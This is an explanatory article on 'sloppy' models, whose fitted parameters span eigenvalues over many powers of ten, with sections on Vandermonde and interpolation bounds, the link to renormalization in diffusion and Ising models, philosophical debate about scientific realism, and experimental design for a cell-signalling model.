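|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| d | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |

UBC's *Fourth homework solutions* gives the four eigenvalues as 1.50, 0.169, 0.0067 and 0.000097. Even with only four parameters, the longest axis of the ellipsoid of near-equal fits is therefore about 125 times its shortest.

The sloppiest eigenvector is (0.03, −0.33, 0.79, −0.51). Raising c alone by 0.79 would lift the curve by 0.79 at t = 1. If a also rises by 0.03, while b falls by 0.33 and d by 0.51, the curve moves by no more than 0.03 anywhere on the interval. The changes nearly cancel because t, t² and t³ have similar shapes there, all rising from 0 to 1.

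These eigenvalues are separated by factors of about 9, 25 and 70, so their spacing is not constant. The total spread grows much more regularly, by a factor of about 30 with each extra term. MathRepo's *Problem 17* lists the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest as 524 for three terms, about 15,500 for four, 477,000 for five and 15 million for six.

Waterfall and colleagues point out that this sloppiness disappears if the modeller writes the same polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials, whose shapes are all distinct. Every eigenvalue then equals 1. Sloppiness therefore depends on the choice of parameters as well as the data.

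### The Vandermonde argument for even spacing

Waterfall and colleagues looked for conditions that would force the eigenvalues to fall by a near-constant factor. They make three assumptions:

- The modeller fits by least squares, and the true parameters reproduce the data exactly.
- The parameters are interchangeable, like the rates in a sum of exponentials, so that swapping any two of them leaves every prediction unchanged.
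- All the parameters lie within a small distance ε of a common value.

Let εⱼ be the deviation of parameter j from that common value. Because the parameters are interchangeable, the predictions can depend on them only through symmetric totals: the sum of the deviations, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes, and so on. A small change in parameter j changes the sum of kth powers at a rate of k·εⱼᵏ⁻¹. The table of sensitivities J is therefore a product of two matrices, J = AV. Matrix A contains the effect of each total on each prediction, along with the factors k, and V contains the powers of the deviations:

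| Row of V | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε |
| 3 | ε₁² | ε₂² | ε₃² | ε² |

A matrix built from successive powers like this is called a Vandermonde matrix. Its singular values, which measure how much it scales vectors in different directions, shrink by about a factor of ε from one to the next. The Hessian is JᵀJ, so its eigenvalues are the squares of these singular values, and the mth eigenvalue is of order ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ or smaller. If ε is 0.1, each eigenvalue is typically about a hundred times smaller than the one before.

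In the two-rate table, lowering the ratio of the rates from 1.2 to 1.1 roughly halves the difference between their logarithms and increases the spread of the eigenvalues by a factor of 3.7. This is close to the factor of four that a dependence on ε² implies.

The argument Waterfall and colleagues published relied on a conjecture about matrices, which they supported with numerical tests. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues later proved it in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018). The theorem only sets an upper limit on each eigenvalue. Even spacing also requires the constants multiplying the powers of ε to be of similar size, and Waterfall and colleagues argue that differences between them matter less as ε shrinks.

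The argument's weak point is its assumption that the parameters are interchangeable. A binding rate and a degradation rate play different roles in a cell, so swapping them would change the predictions. The argument also implies almost perfectly regular gaps between the logarithms of the eigenvalues. The radionuclide spectrum has such gaps, but those in the PC12 model's spectrum are irregular, even though its eigenvalues are evenly spread overall.

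Waterfall and colleagues suggest that real models contain several hidden groups of nearly interchangeable parameters, each with its own regular spectrum, and that overlaying these spectra makes the gaps irregular. They found this effect in a controlled case with 48 decay rates scattered over a factor of about 10²¹. The spectrum resembled those of the real models, and they could reproduce its statistics by overlaying several spectra from narrower ranges. When they also made the starting amounts of the substances unknown, each class of parameters had a regular spectrum by itself, but the combined spectrum was irregular. The hidden groups remain a conjecture for reaction networks.

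Many parameters alone do not produce the pattern. Waterfall and colleagues also computed spectra for 48 by 48 random matrices. A single symmetric matrix was not sloppy. A product of five random matrices had eigenvalues spread over a huge range, but the gaps between them varied differently from those in sloppy models.

### The model manifold

*Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2009) gives an argument based on the set of all predictions a model can make. The argument doesn't require interchangeable parameters.

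A sum of two exponentials, evaluated at three times, gives three numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Changing the two rates moves the point, and all possible rates trace out a curved surface called the model manifold. With N parameters and M measurements, the manifold is an N-dimensional surface in M-dimensional space. The data are another point in that space, and the best fit is the point on the manifold closest to the data. The Fisher matrix gives the distance the prediction moves, in units of the noise, when the parameters change slightly.

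The manifold has edges because even extreme parameter values give finite predictions. In the two-rate example, the total stays between 0 and 2, and the edges lie where a rate is zero, where a rate is infinite, or where the two rates are equal. A width of the manifold is the distance between opposite edges. The widths do not depend on how the modeller writes the parameters, but the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix do. Transtrum and colleagues note in their 2015 review that changing the units of one rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column in the matrix by 1000 without changing the predictions.

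### Why each width is smaller than the last

Transtrum and colleagues explain the widths by treating a fit as a kind of interpolation. If a smooth curve's values are known at a few times, its values in between can't vary much.

They illustrate this with a sum of infinitely many decaying exponentials, all with positive coefficients. Suppose the sum starts at 1 and we want its value at t = 0.75. The table shows how much that value can vary as we fix the sum at more times. We set the value at t = 1 to 1/e, and each later value to the midpoint of the range still possible at that time.

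| Values fixed so far | Possible range of y(0.75) | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| y(0) = 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| also y(1) = 0.368 | 0.368 to 0.472 | 0.104 |
| also y(0.5) = 0.487 | 0.407 to 0.423 | 0.017 |
| also y(0.25) = 0.607 | 0.413 to 0.420 | 0.007 |

The model has infinitely many parameters, yet four values determine a fifth to within about ±1%. Fixing a value takes a slice through the manifold, so the table shows the slices getting thinner as more values are fixed.

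The general argument uses a standard formula for the error of interpolation. Exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through n points of a curve f. At any other time t, the gap between the curve and the polynomial is

(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) · f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n!

Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative and ξ is some time within the range of the points. Let R be the time over which the curve typically changes, so that f⁽ⁿ⁾/n! is roughly R⁻ⁿ. Fixing one more point then multiplies the gap by about (t − tₙ₊₁)/R, which is less than 1 if the measurements are close together compared with R. The last step in the table shrinks the gap less than the two before it because t = 0.25 is twice as far from 0.75 as t = 0.5 or t = 1 is.

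If the measurements are about evenly spaced, each width is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Transtrum and colleagues call a manifold of this shape a hyper-ribbon. The length of an ordinary ribbon greatly exceeds its width, which in turn greatly exceeds its thickness, and a hyper-ribbon continues this pattern through many dimensions.

The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of parameters, so a thin manifold does not by itself make them small. The manifold's widths and the eigenvalues are linked because modellers tend to use parameters whose natural range of variation carries the predictions from one edge of the manifold to the other. Transtrum and colleagues tested this link by starting near the middle of a manifold and following the straightest possible path along each eigenvector until it reached an edge. For a sum of exponentials with an eight-dimensional manifold,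 the widths and the square roots of the eigenvalues both spanned about four powers of ten and matched closely. They found the same agreement in a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs.

In the PC12 model, the manifold's widths were spaced like the square roots of the eigenvalues but were several powers of ten smaller. Transtrum and colleagues believe that typical starting points for this model lie near a corner of the manifold, where every path soon reaches an edge. The eigenvalues at one point can therefore be a poor guide to the manifold's size even when they give the right relative widths.

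### The bounds, and the models they cover

The interpolation argument contains several "roughly"s. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues turned it into proved limits on the widths.

The predicted curve can be written as a power series in time, with time rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the curve is smooth enough, the kth coefficient shrinks at least as fast as R⁻ᵏ, for some R greater than 1. The predictions at the measured times equal a matrix of powers of those times, multiplied by the coefficients. This is again a Vandermonde matrix, but it now contains measurement times instead of parameter values, so the parameters can enter the model in any way. The matrix turns a ball of allowed coefficients into a long, thin ellipsoid. Apart from the error from cutting off the series, the manifold must lie inside this ellipsoid, whose jth width is at most a constant times R⁻ʲ. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues obtain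 a faster rate of decay by using Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate smooth curves more efficiently than powers of time.

They tried the limits on three unrelated models: a sum of eleven exponentials, the speed of an enzyme reaction as the amount of its substrate varies, and the number of infected people in an epidemic. With eleven measurements and the same smoothness condition, R = 2, a single ellipsoid contained all three manifolds. Each of the ellipsoid's widths is about 3.8 times smaller than the one before, so the tenth is more than 100,000 times smaller than the first. The widths of the three manifolds shrank at close to this rate.

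The theorem applies to models fitted by least squares whose predictions vary smoothly with something the experimenter controls, such as time or concentration. The number of parameters does not matter. If the predictions are smooth but have no convergent power series, the widths still shrink, at a rate that depends on how smooth the predictions are.

With two controls, such as time and temperature, the widths shrink more slowly. A polynomial in two variables has one constant term, two first-degree terms, three second-degree terms and so on. The bounds on the widths come in groups of the same sizes, so the factor between successive widths is no longer constant. The same counting seems to explain why fitting a flat plane in 48 dimensions is not sloppy, since a function of 48 controls has 48 first-degree terms, which all fall in the same group.

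A signalling model also predicts a separate curve for every molecule and every experimental condition. The theorem limits each curve separately, so on its own it would allow the whole model one wide direction per curve before the widths had to shrink. A spectrum as sloppy as the PC12 model's therefore seems to require some further compensation between the curves.

The theorem does not cover models that predict probabilities. In their 2021 review, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues show hyper-ribbons for several of these models, including the Ising model of magnetism and the standard model of the cosmic microwave background, but the theorem's bounds do not explain them. For neural networks, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) examines a possible cause in the training data, whose correlation matrix can have geometrically decaying eigenvalues.

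Transtrum and colleagues do not expect a model to be sloppy if the data measure each parameter individually or if its predictions depend chaotically on the parameters. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a study of power systems, still calls it an open question why sloppiness is so widespread, and rates the geometric arguments as the best explanation so far. That seems fair, since sloppiness appears in more models than the proofs cover.

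### Why no sharp line separates stiff from sloppy

If each eigenvalue is smaller than the last by a similar factor, no natural cutoff separates the stiff ones from the rest. For example, if each is a tenth of the one before, the standard deviations of the parameter combinations grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, at each step. If the data determine the stiffest combination to 1%, they determine the next ones to about 3%, 10%, 32% and 100%. A modeller who wants 20% precision would call three combinations stiff. With a tenth of the noise, they would call five stiff in the same model. If a gap of a factor of a million followed the third eigenvalue, they would count three at either noise level.

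In *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with an eleven-parameter model of an electrical generator. An earlier analysis had used an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.01 and described the model as effectively six-dimensional. When Kumar and colleagues recomputed the spectrum, the fifth eigenvalue was 0.21, the sixth 0.0093 and the seventh 0.00028. The sixth is just below the cutoff, so a strict count gives five dimensions.

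### Too little data, separated time scales and bifurcations

Gutenkunst and colleagues discuss three other possible causes of sloppiness that Brown and Sethna had raised for the PC12 model. Brown and Sethna doubted that these could explain all of the model's sloppiness.

Models can be sloppy even when data are plentiful, so the simplest explanation, a shortage of data, does not cover every case. All 17 models in the survey were sloppy even with complete records of every molecule, and the radionuclide and cubic polynomial models are sloppy even with continuous data. The explanation is still partly right, because on the interpolation account many of the measurements are redundant. A hundred points on a smooth curve may contain little more information than the first five or six, so the number of measurements can far exceed the number of parameters while the effective number of measurements does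 not.

A wide separation of time scales may also make models sloppy, since data on slow reactions contain little information about fast ones. To test this, Gutenkunst and colleagues set every rate constant and concentration in the PC12 model to 1 and recomputed the eigenvalues, which still spread roughly evenly over five powers of ten. A model can therefore be sloppy without separated scales. Transtrum and colleagues plot a spectrum for the original model that covers at least fifteen powers of ten. The two calculations may not be strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the original range came from differences in scale.

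Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Structural Susceptibility and Separation of Time Scales in the van der Pol Oscillator*, varied the separation of time scales directly. The van der Pol oscillator is a standard equation for a system that repeatedly drifts slowly and then jumps. Its parameter μ sets how much faster the jumps are than the drift. The equation has no other parameters, so they added 14 small polynomial terms and measured how strongly each term's coefficient affected the cycle. The eigenvalues already spanned 11 powers of ten at μ = 1, where the time scales are not separated, and they spanned 18 at μ = 100, where the time scales differ by a factor of 10,000.

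The increase occurs because the measure of fit sums errors over time, so errors during the jumps count for less as the jumps get shorter. Terms that affect only the jumps therefore become sloppier, while terms that alter the slow drift stay stiff. The eigenvalues also gather into two clusters as μ grows, unlike the even spread of a typical sloppy model. The range of 11 powers of ten at μ = 1 is less surprising than it looks, because Chachra and colleagues used polynomial coefficients as their parameters, and these tend to be sloppy anyway.

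In the generator model, the sloppiness comes mostly from separated time scales. The two sloppiest parameters are the rotor's inertia and the friction on it, with eigenvalues nine and eleven orders of magnitude below the largest. These parameters govern the machine's most visible motion, the swing of the rotor after a disturbance, but the swing dies out within about a second and the data cover only the period from three to five seconds. By then the rotor follows slowly changing magnetic fluxes, and to a first approximation the equations for that slow motion contain neither inertia nor friction.

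The swing shifts the fluxes slightly before it dies out, and this shift lasts into the recording, but Kumar and colleagues calculate that changes in other parameters can imitate more than 99.6% of its effect. Their analysis explains why the earlier study found four of its five unidentifiable parameters to be so. The fifth, a difference between two of the machine's reactances, is sloppy because its effect resembles those of other slow parameters, not because of time scales.

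The remaining possible explanation is a nearby bifurcation, a point where a small change in a parameter alters the kind of behaviour a system shows, for example from steady to oscillating. Gutenkunst and colleagues reject it because the small eigenvalues near a bifurcation belong to the system's changing variables, such as concentrations, whereas their survey concerns its fixed parameters. The argument is reasonable, but they report no calculation comparable to the one with all the constants set to 1. The bounds don't help either, because Quinn, Abbott and colleagues note that models with diverging time scales, which are typical near many bifurcations, usually violate the smoothness assumptions.

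## Does sloppiness explain why simple physical theories work?

Many physical theories describe complicated matter with very few numbers. The diffusion equation, for example, uses a single constant to predict how a drop of dye spreads through still water, although each dye particle collides with enormous numbers of water molecules. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, argue that such theories work for the same reason that sloppy models make good predictions. A microscopic model's behaviour may depend on all its parameters when observed closely, but over long times or large distances it depends on only a few stiff combinations of them, which are the parameters of the simple theory. They tested the idea on randomly hopping particles and a magnet, two systems for which physicists already knew the simple theory.

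### Particles hopping along a line

In the hopping model, particles move along a row of sites. At each time step, a particle stays where it is or jumps up to three sites left or right. The model has seven parameters, one rate for each of these moves. All the particles start on the same site, and after t steps an experimenter measures the share on each site, with the same error at every site. Machta and colleagues set all seven rates to 1/7 and computed the Fisher matrix for different values of t.

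After one step, the share of particles two sites to the right is simply the rate for jumping two sites right. Each measurement gives one rate, all seven eigenvalues are equal, and the model isn't sloppy at all. After several steps, particles can reach the same site by many routes, so each measurement depends on many of the rates at once. For measurement noise of size 1, their formula for the matrix gives these eigenvalues:

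| Combination of rates | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | 1 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 18 |
| Drift (average movement per step) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| Diffusion constant (speed of spreading) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Skew (lopsidedness) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| Sixth of the seven | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0023 | 0.00000005 |

The total number appears in the table because the model doesn't force the rates to add up to 1. If they add up to slightly more, the number of particles grows.

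Suppose the measurement error is 0.01. After one step, the experimenter knows every combination of rates to within 0.01. After seven steps, the error is about 0.002 for the total, 0.009 for the drift, 0.05 for the diffusion constant, 0.4 for the skew and 46 for the sixth combination. A rate must lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 46 means the data contain no useful information about that combination.

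This again happens because changes in one rate can compensate for changes in others. The sensitivity of the final distribution to each rate is t times the distribution after t − 1 steps, shifted by the length of that jump. The seven sensitivities are therefore copies of the same curve, shifted by between −3 and 3 sites. The curve widens in proportion to √t, and once it is much wider than three sites, the copies nearly coincide.

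Raising all seven rates together adds up the copies and makes the bump taller, which changes the total number of particles. Raising the rates for jumps to the right and lowering those to the left subtracts copies from one another. Only the small difference between a bump and a shifted bump remains, and this is the effect of the drift. The diffusion constant corresponds to a difference between such differences, the skew to one more difference, and so on. Each extra difference weakens the effect by about N/√(Dt), the ratio of the longest jump, N, to the width of the bump, where D is the diffusion constant. Eigenvalues depend on the square of the effect, so at late times they scale as

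λₙ ~ t² × (N²/Dt)^(n + ½)

with n = 0 for the total number, 1 for the drift, 2 for the diffusion constant and 3 for the skew. The first two eigenvalues eventually grow, as t^1.5 and t^0.5. The third falls as t^−0.5 and the fourth as t^−1.5.

The diffusion constant therefore also becomes harder to measure, though more slowly than anything below it in the table. It stays in the simple theory because random motion always involves some spreading. The total drops out if particles can't appear or vanish, and the drift drops out if nothing pushes them one way. But the diffusion constant can't be zero if the skew or any higher term is nonzero, so after enough time it outweighs those terms.

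This agrees with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent jumps approaches a bell curve described by only its mean and width. Transtrum and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of particles hopping on a plane, one landing anywhere in a triangle around its last position and the other anywhere in a square. If both kinds have the same average movement and spread, the clouds they form look quite different after one step but become indistinguishable after several.

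Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, analyze a version where a slow instrument follows a particle for a fixed time but records its position only every n steps. The information about the drift does not change, because the drift depends only on where the particle starts and ends. Information about the width of the jumps falls as 1/n, and information about their skew as 1/n². These powers differ from the ones above because the experimenter records something different, but in both versions the information about each combination falls by one more factor of time than the information about the one before.

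### Spins in a magnet

Diffusion is an easier case because the individual jumps average out. In a magnet near its critical temperature, where it gains or loses its magnetism, fluctuations remain large at every scale. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each pointing up or down, with neighbours tending to align. Machta and colleagues simulated a 64 by 64 grid at the critical temperature. The 13 parameters in their version are a magnetic field and the strengths of the couplings between nearby spins.

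When every spin is visible, two eigenvalues are large near the critical temperature. The other eleven are similar in size, so the spectrum lacks the even spread of a sloppy model. Machta and colleagues then hid half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remainder, and so on. After each round, they computed how well the visible spins determined the original 13 parameters. This required simulating many arrangements of the hidden spins for each pattern of visible ones.

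The two large eigenvalues, one for the magnetic field and one for the distance from the critical temperature, hardly changed. The rest shrank by a steady factor in each round, and even the slowest to shrink roughly halved each time, as did the number of visible spins. A sloppy spectrum therefore developed as the observations became coarser. Quinn and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that the field sets the overall balance between up and down spins and the temperature sets how far the alignment extends, so both leave traces in a sparse sample. The other parameter combinations affect only the fine arrangement of the spins, which a sparse sample doesn't record.

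### Relevant and irrelevant directions

Physicists had already singled out the same two combinations using the renormalization group, a procedure developed in the 1960s and 1970s for finding how a model changes with the scale of observation. Physicists remove the finest detail, for example by leaving out every second spin, and write down a model of the same kind for what remains. They then rescale lengths so that neighbouring spins are as far apart as before, compare the new parameters with the old ones, and repeat the process.

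Some parameter values, called fixed points, stay the same under this procedure. Near a fixed point, shrinking all lengths by a factor b multiplies each small deviation from it by b^y, where the exponent y depends on the direction of the deviation. A direction is relevant if y is positive, so that deviations grow, and irrelevant if y is negative, so that they shrink. If y is zero, the direction is marginal.

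For the two-dimensional Ising model, the exponent is 1 for the temperature and 15/8 for the magnetic field, so halving all lengths doubles the deviation from the critical temperature and multiplies the field by about 3.7. Because no other deviation grows, materials with different microscopic couplings can behave identically at large scales. This is why the Ising model also describes the critical point of a liquid and its vapour.

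Each step of renormalization replaces the model with a coarser one and follows how the parameters change. Machta and colleagues instead kept the original parameters and tracked how much information the coarse data contained about them. Throwing away data cannot add information, so no eigenvalue can grow in their calculation. Relevant directions stand out because the coarse data keep the information about them, while information about irrelevant directions shrinks as b^(2y − d), where d is the number of spatial dimensions. Raju and colleagues later derived this pattern analytically. It holds only while the spacing of the visible spins is smaller than the distance over which spins are correlated. At larger spacings, information about the relevant directions shrinks too.

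The match between "relevant" and "stiff" is close but not perfect. By the scaling argument in Machta and colleagues' supplement, the data reliably keep information about a relevant direction only if its exponent is greater than d/2. They still lose information about a direction with a smaller positive exponent, even though it is relevant in the usual sense. The temperature in the two-dimensional Ising model has an exponent of exactly d/2. The data also lose information about the diffusion constant, which is marginal. The philosopher David Freeborn points out in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) that renormalization also doesn't necessarily follow the sloppiest directions through parameter space.

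Physicists have since used the same eigenvalues to study fine-tuning, the puzzle of why some microscopic parameters seem to have precisely adjusted values. *Naturalness and Fisher Information* (2026) treats a direction in the space of microscopic parameters as less natural when its eigenvalue is larger, because a small change along a direction with a large eigenvalue would visibly alter what experimenters observe.

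### Where calculation gives way to analogy

The link between renormalization and sloppiness has been calculated directly for hopping particles. For the two-dimensional Ising model, it rests on simulations and a scaling argument that agree with each other. Raju and colleagues extend the argument to classical systems near a critical point, assuming that the parameters change linearly under renormalization. They call this argument somewhat technical and say their confidence in it comes from the earlier simulations. *Functional Renormalization Group as a Ricci Flow* (2026) notes that no fully established principle yet connects exact renormalization to the geometry of Fisher information, and proposes one.

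For models of cells, the link is an analogy. Machta and colleagues trace the sloppiness of their two physical examples to the small ratio of the microscopic scale to the scale of observation. They acknowledge that many other sciences have no such separation of scales, so researchers cannot coarsen those models in the same systematic way. Those models share the shape of the spectrum, and its consequences for prediction, with the two physical examples. Quinn and colleagues say only that the two sorts of sloppiness "may be qualitatively similar".

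*Invariance before structure* (2026), a paper on how learning systems form compact descriptions, distinguishes compressing a system's states from compressing its parameters. Compressing states means replacing many microscopic variables with a few coarse ones, as renormalization does. Compressing parameters amounts to sloppiness. Machta and colleagues show that coarsening the states produces sloppiness in two physical systems, but this doesn't establish that all sloppiness comes from coarsening. The cubic polynomial in the previous section is sloppy and involves no coarsening.

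The biological evidence also fits the physical account imperfectly. Machta and colleagues write that biological models are sloppy only when modellers fit them to experiments on collective behaviour. Yet the 17 models in the earlier survey were sloppy even with complete records of every molecule, which do not seem coarse. A defender could answer that each concentration already results from many reactions, so the equivalent of watching a single hop would be measuring each reaction separately. That seems reasonable, but "coarse" then has a much looser meaning than it does for the magnet, where the experimenter hides a known fraction of the spins.

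### Is this why the world is comprehensible?

Transtrum and colleagues argue in their 2015 review that sloppiness is the underlying reason people can understand the universe, even though a complete description would be hopelessly complicated. A simple model that captures a system's stiff parameter combinations will predict well, and scientists can find such a model without knowing the rest. For example, two liquids with different molecules flow alike if they have the same density and viscosity. The review also suggests that macroeconomics would be impossible if a country's daily output depended on what everyone had eaten for breakfast.

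The review labels this part speculation and raises doubts about it. It expresses confidence that the simplicity of physics doesn't depend on how human brains work. In biology and economics, simplicity may be partly a selection effect, because scientists choose subjects in which they can see patterns. A cell circuit with hundreds of parameters that each controlled something different and important would be incomprehensible, so researchers might never try to model it. But such a circuit would probably also have trouble evolving, so evolution itself may favour systems that people can understand.

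Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, accepts that simple models can work well for sloppy systems but argues that this only partly explains the success of science. It shows that a simple model can succeed if a system is sloppy, but not why so many real systems should be sloppy. The mathematical results of the previous section help by showing how sloppiness can follow from interchangeable parameters or smooth predictions, but they leave open why real systems so often have those properties. Freeborn also sees no clear way to find out how often they do.

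Freeborn also offers a reply for the other side, which is that any explanation of science's success from within science has to stop somewhere. How satisfying the stopping point is depends on the system. For hopping particles, the explanation stops at the conditions that jumps are independent and have a finite spread, which an experimenter can check. An economy or an ecosystem has no comparably short list of conditions to check, so the argument is much weaker there.

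Freeborn's other objection concerns scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Some philosophers use renormalization to defend realism about quantum field theories, the basis of modern particle physics. Physicists don't know what happens at the highest energies, but many different possibilities would lead to the same theory at the energies they can test. The parts of the theory that don't depend on the unknown details therefore seem likely to survive future discoveries. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) relates this idea to sloppiness by comparing fluctuations too fine for an apparatus to resolve to sloppy parameters. These fluctuations can change freely without affecting testable predictions.

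According to Freeborn, sloppiness protects a theory only against some kinds of change. The simple model survives if new measurements alter the sloppy parameters. It also survives if a more detailed model replaces it and reduces to it under the right conditions. But sloppiness doesn't protect it against an alternative that nobody has thought of.

Freeborn borrows an example from the philosopher Laura Ruetsche. In the late nineteenth century, astronomical data conflicted with Newton's law of gravity. Physicists could have added correction terms to the law, and a procedure much like renormalization would have led from the corrected theory back to Newton's law. General relativity, which replaced Newton's law, starts from different assumptions and lies outside the family of corrected Newtonian theories. A calculation showing that every theory in a family leads to the same simple law is reassuring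 only if the true theory belongs to that family.

Freeborn thinks that even if the argument from sloppiness succeeded, it would justify only a very limited realism. A stiff combination of parameters may keep its value when the theory changes but take on a different meaning. In a simplified version of the PC12 model, for example, one parameter appears to be the rate of a single reaction, but in the full model it represents a relation between several reactions.

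Freeborn still credits the geometric approach with bringing several methods of simplifying theories, including some forms of renormalization, into one framework. It also replaces the vague question of why science succeeds with the narrower one of why so many systems are sloppy. In the 2024 paper, Freeborn compares building simple theories with machine-learning methods that compress data, and argues that both assume real systems contain enough regularity to make compression possible. On this reading, sloppiness makes that assumption precise, but why so much of the world satisfies it is still an open question outside the cases physicists have worked out.

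## Can better experiments pin down the parameters?

In their survey of seventeen cell models, Gutenkunst and colleagues measured sloppiness under the experimental conditions of the original papers. They concluded that fits would leave many rate constants poorly determined even with very good data. This left open whether different experiments could determine them better. A better choice of experiments should help if sloppiness comes from the experiments chosen, but no experiment will remove it if it belongs to the cell itself. Sloppiness might also come from the modeller's choice of parameters, in which case rewriting the equations would remove it without new data.

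### Five experiments for 48 rate constants

In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* (2010), Apgar, Witmer and colleagues searched by computer for experiments that would determine every rate constant in the PC12 model. Each of the 164,500 candidate experiments combined a dose of EGF with a dose of NGF, and could also raise or lower the amounts of up to three proteins a hundredfold. They calculated a Hessian for each candidate, assuming complete records of every molecule with errors of 10%. The Hessian for a combination of experiments is the sum of the individual Hessians, so they could evaluate any combination by addition.

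Apgar and colleagues searched for the best single experiment, then for the one that added most to it, and so on. The first experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. Five experiments together determined all 48 combinations, and all 48 individual constants, to that precision. The experiments had to complement each other. When the researchers added experiments at random, or in order of how informative each was alone, even 20 were not enough.

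Simpler experiments determined fewer constants. Varying only the doses determined 25. Changing one protein at a time determined 45 with 17 experiments, and changing up to two at a time determined 47 with eight experiments.

Much of the gain came from the way enzymes respond to their substrate, the molecule they act on. The model uses the standard Michaelis–Menten formula for the speed of a reaction:

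v = k[E][S] / (K + [S])

Here [E] and [S] are the amounts of enzyme and substrate, k is the enzyme's top speed, and K is the amount of substrate at which it reaches half that speed. In the undisturbed cell, many of these enzymes have far less substrate than K. The formula then reduces to (k/K)[E][S], so the data determine only the ratio k/K. Some of the selected experiments raised the substrate until the speed approached k[E], so their data determine k separately.

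Suppose an experimenter measures the speed twice, with a 10% error each time, and knows [E] and [S] exactly. The linear method gives these uncertainties:

| Substrate in the two measurements | Error in k/K | Error in K | Larger eigenvalue divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01K and 0.02K | 23% | A factor of two million | 165,000 |
| 0.01K and 100K | 10% | 14% | 7 |

The first pair effectively sets no upper limit on K. With the same enzyme and formula, changing one measurement determines both constants and removes almost all of the spread in the eigenvalues.

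The five designed experiments also supplied far more data than the original fit had used. *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* (Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna, 2011) attributes part of the improvement to this increase. The lecture slides *Optimal Experimental Design* (Transtrum, 2017) put the increase at about 200 times as many measurements, with errors of 10% instead of the 20% assumed for the original data. The eigenvalues still span five powers of ten, so the model remains sloppy even with every constant well determined. But the slides also say that Apgar and colleagues' main conclusions still hold. The amount of data can't fully explain the improvement, because the 20 randomly chosen experiments had equally detailed records and still fell short.

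Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, restate their finding that the parameters are "in principle knowable". By this point the two groups seem to have agreed on the calculation. It was less clear whether the method would work without knowing the model's true parameter values, which the search had used to choose the experiments.

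Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, removed this advantage. They treated the published model as the real cell and generated noisy data from it. They then fitted a copy of the model that started with the wrong constants, used that fit to choose the next experiment, and repeated. After one ordinary experiment and six chosen ones, nearly all 48 constants were within 10% of their true values and none was off by more than 30%. The fitted model's errors in predicting active Erk across all 150,475 candidate experiments were almost always below 10%.

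The procedure also tolerated some experimental imprecision. It needed ten chosen experiments when the protein changes varied at random between no effect and a thousandfold effect and the search didn't account for this variation. It needed 22 with measurement errors of a factor of two. All of these experiments were simulated, though, and nearly all required changing three proteins at once and recording all 32 molecules.

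### How the experiment shapes the eigenvalues

Apgar and colleagues showed that experiments can shrink the uncertainties but didn't explain what causes the sloppy pattern. Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, looked for the cause in the table of sensitivities. They began with a table of independent random numbers for 30 parameters and 100 measurements. Its eigenvalues spanned only a factor of about ten.

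They then added features of real experiments one at a time. They made neighbouring rows similar, since measurements close together in time have similar sensitivities, and this widened the spread to as much as four powers of ten. They divided the table into independent blocks because researchers usually combine several experiments. They also set 95% of the entries to zero, since most measurements depend on only a few of the parameters. With suitable settings, the resulting eigenvalues spread almost evenly over six powers of ten, like those of the surveyed cell models, although the numbers did not describe any particular cell.

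The simulation shows that these features are enough to produce a sloppy spectrum, but not that they cause sloppiness in every real model. The table of sensitivities for a published gene-network model did look similar, though. Tönsing and colleagues also point out that the survey's continuous records amount to very dense sampling, which they think favours sloppiness. This is consistent with the survey's argument that missing data isn't the cause, because denser sampling can raise all the eigenvalues without making them more equal.

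One proposed way to reduce sloppiness is to choose measurements that repeat each other as little as possible. Tönsing and colleagues tried this on a model of six genes with 29 parameters, choosing from 53,040 possible measurements. They found designs that were not sloppy, which they defined as having a spread of no more than a factor of a thousand. An experimenter can choose measurement times and disturb parts of the network, but the model's structure determines which parameters affect which measurements. This is why *A regularization method for the parameter estimation problem in ordinary differential equations* (2018) attributes sloppiness to the system and the experiment acting together.

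### When the chosen experiments break the model

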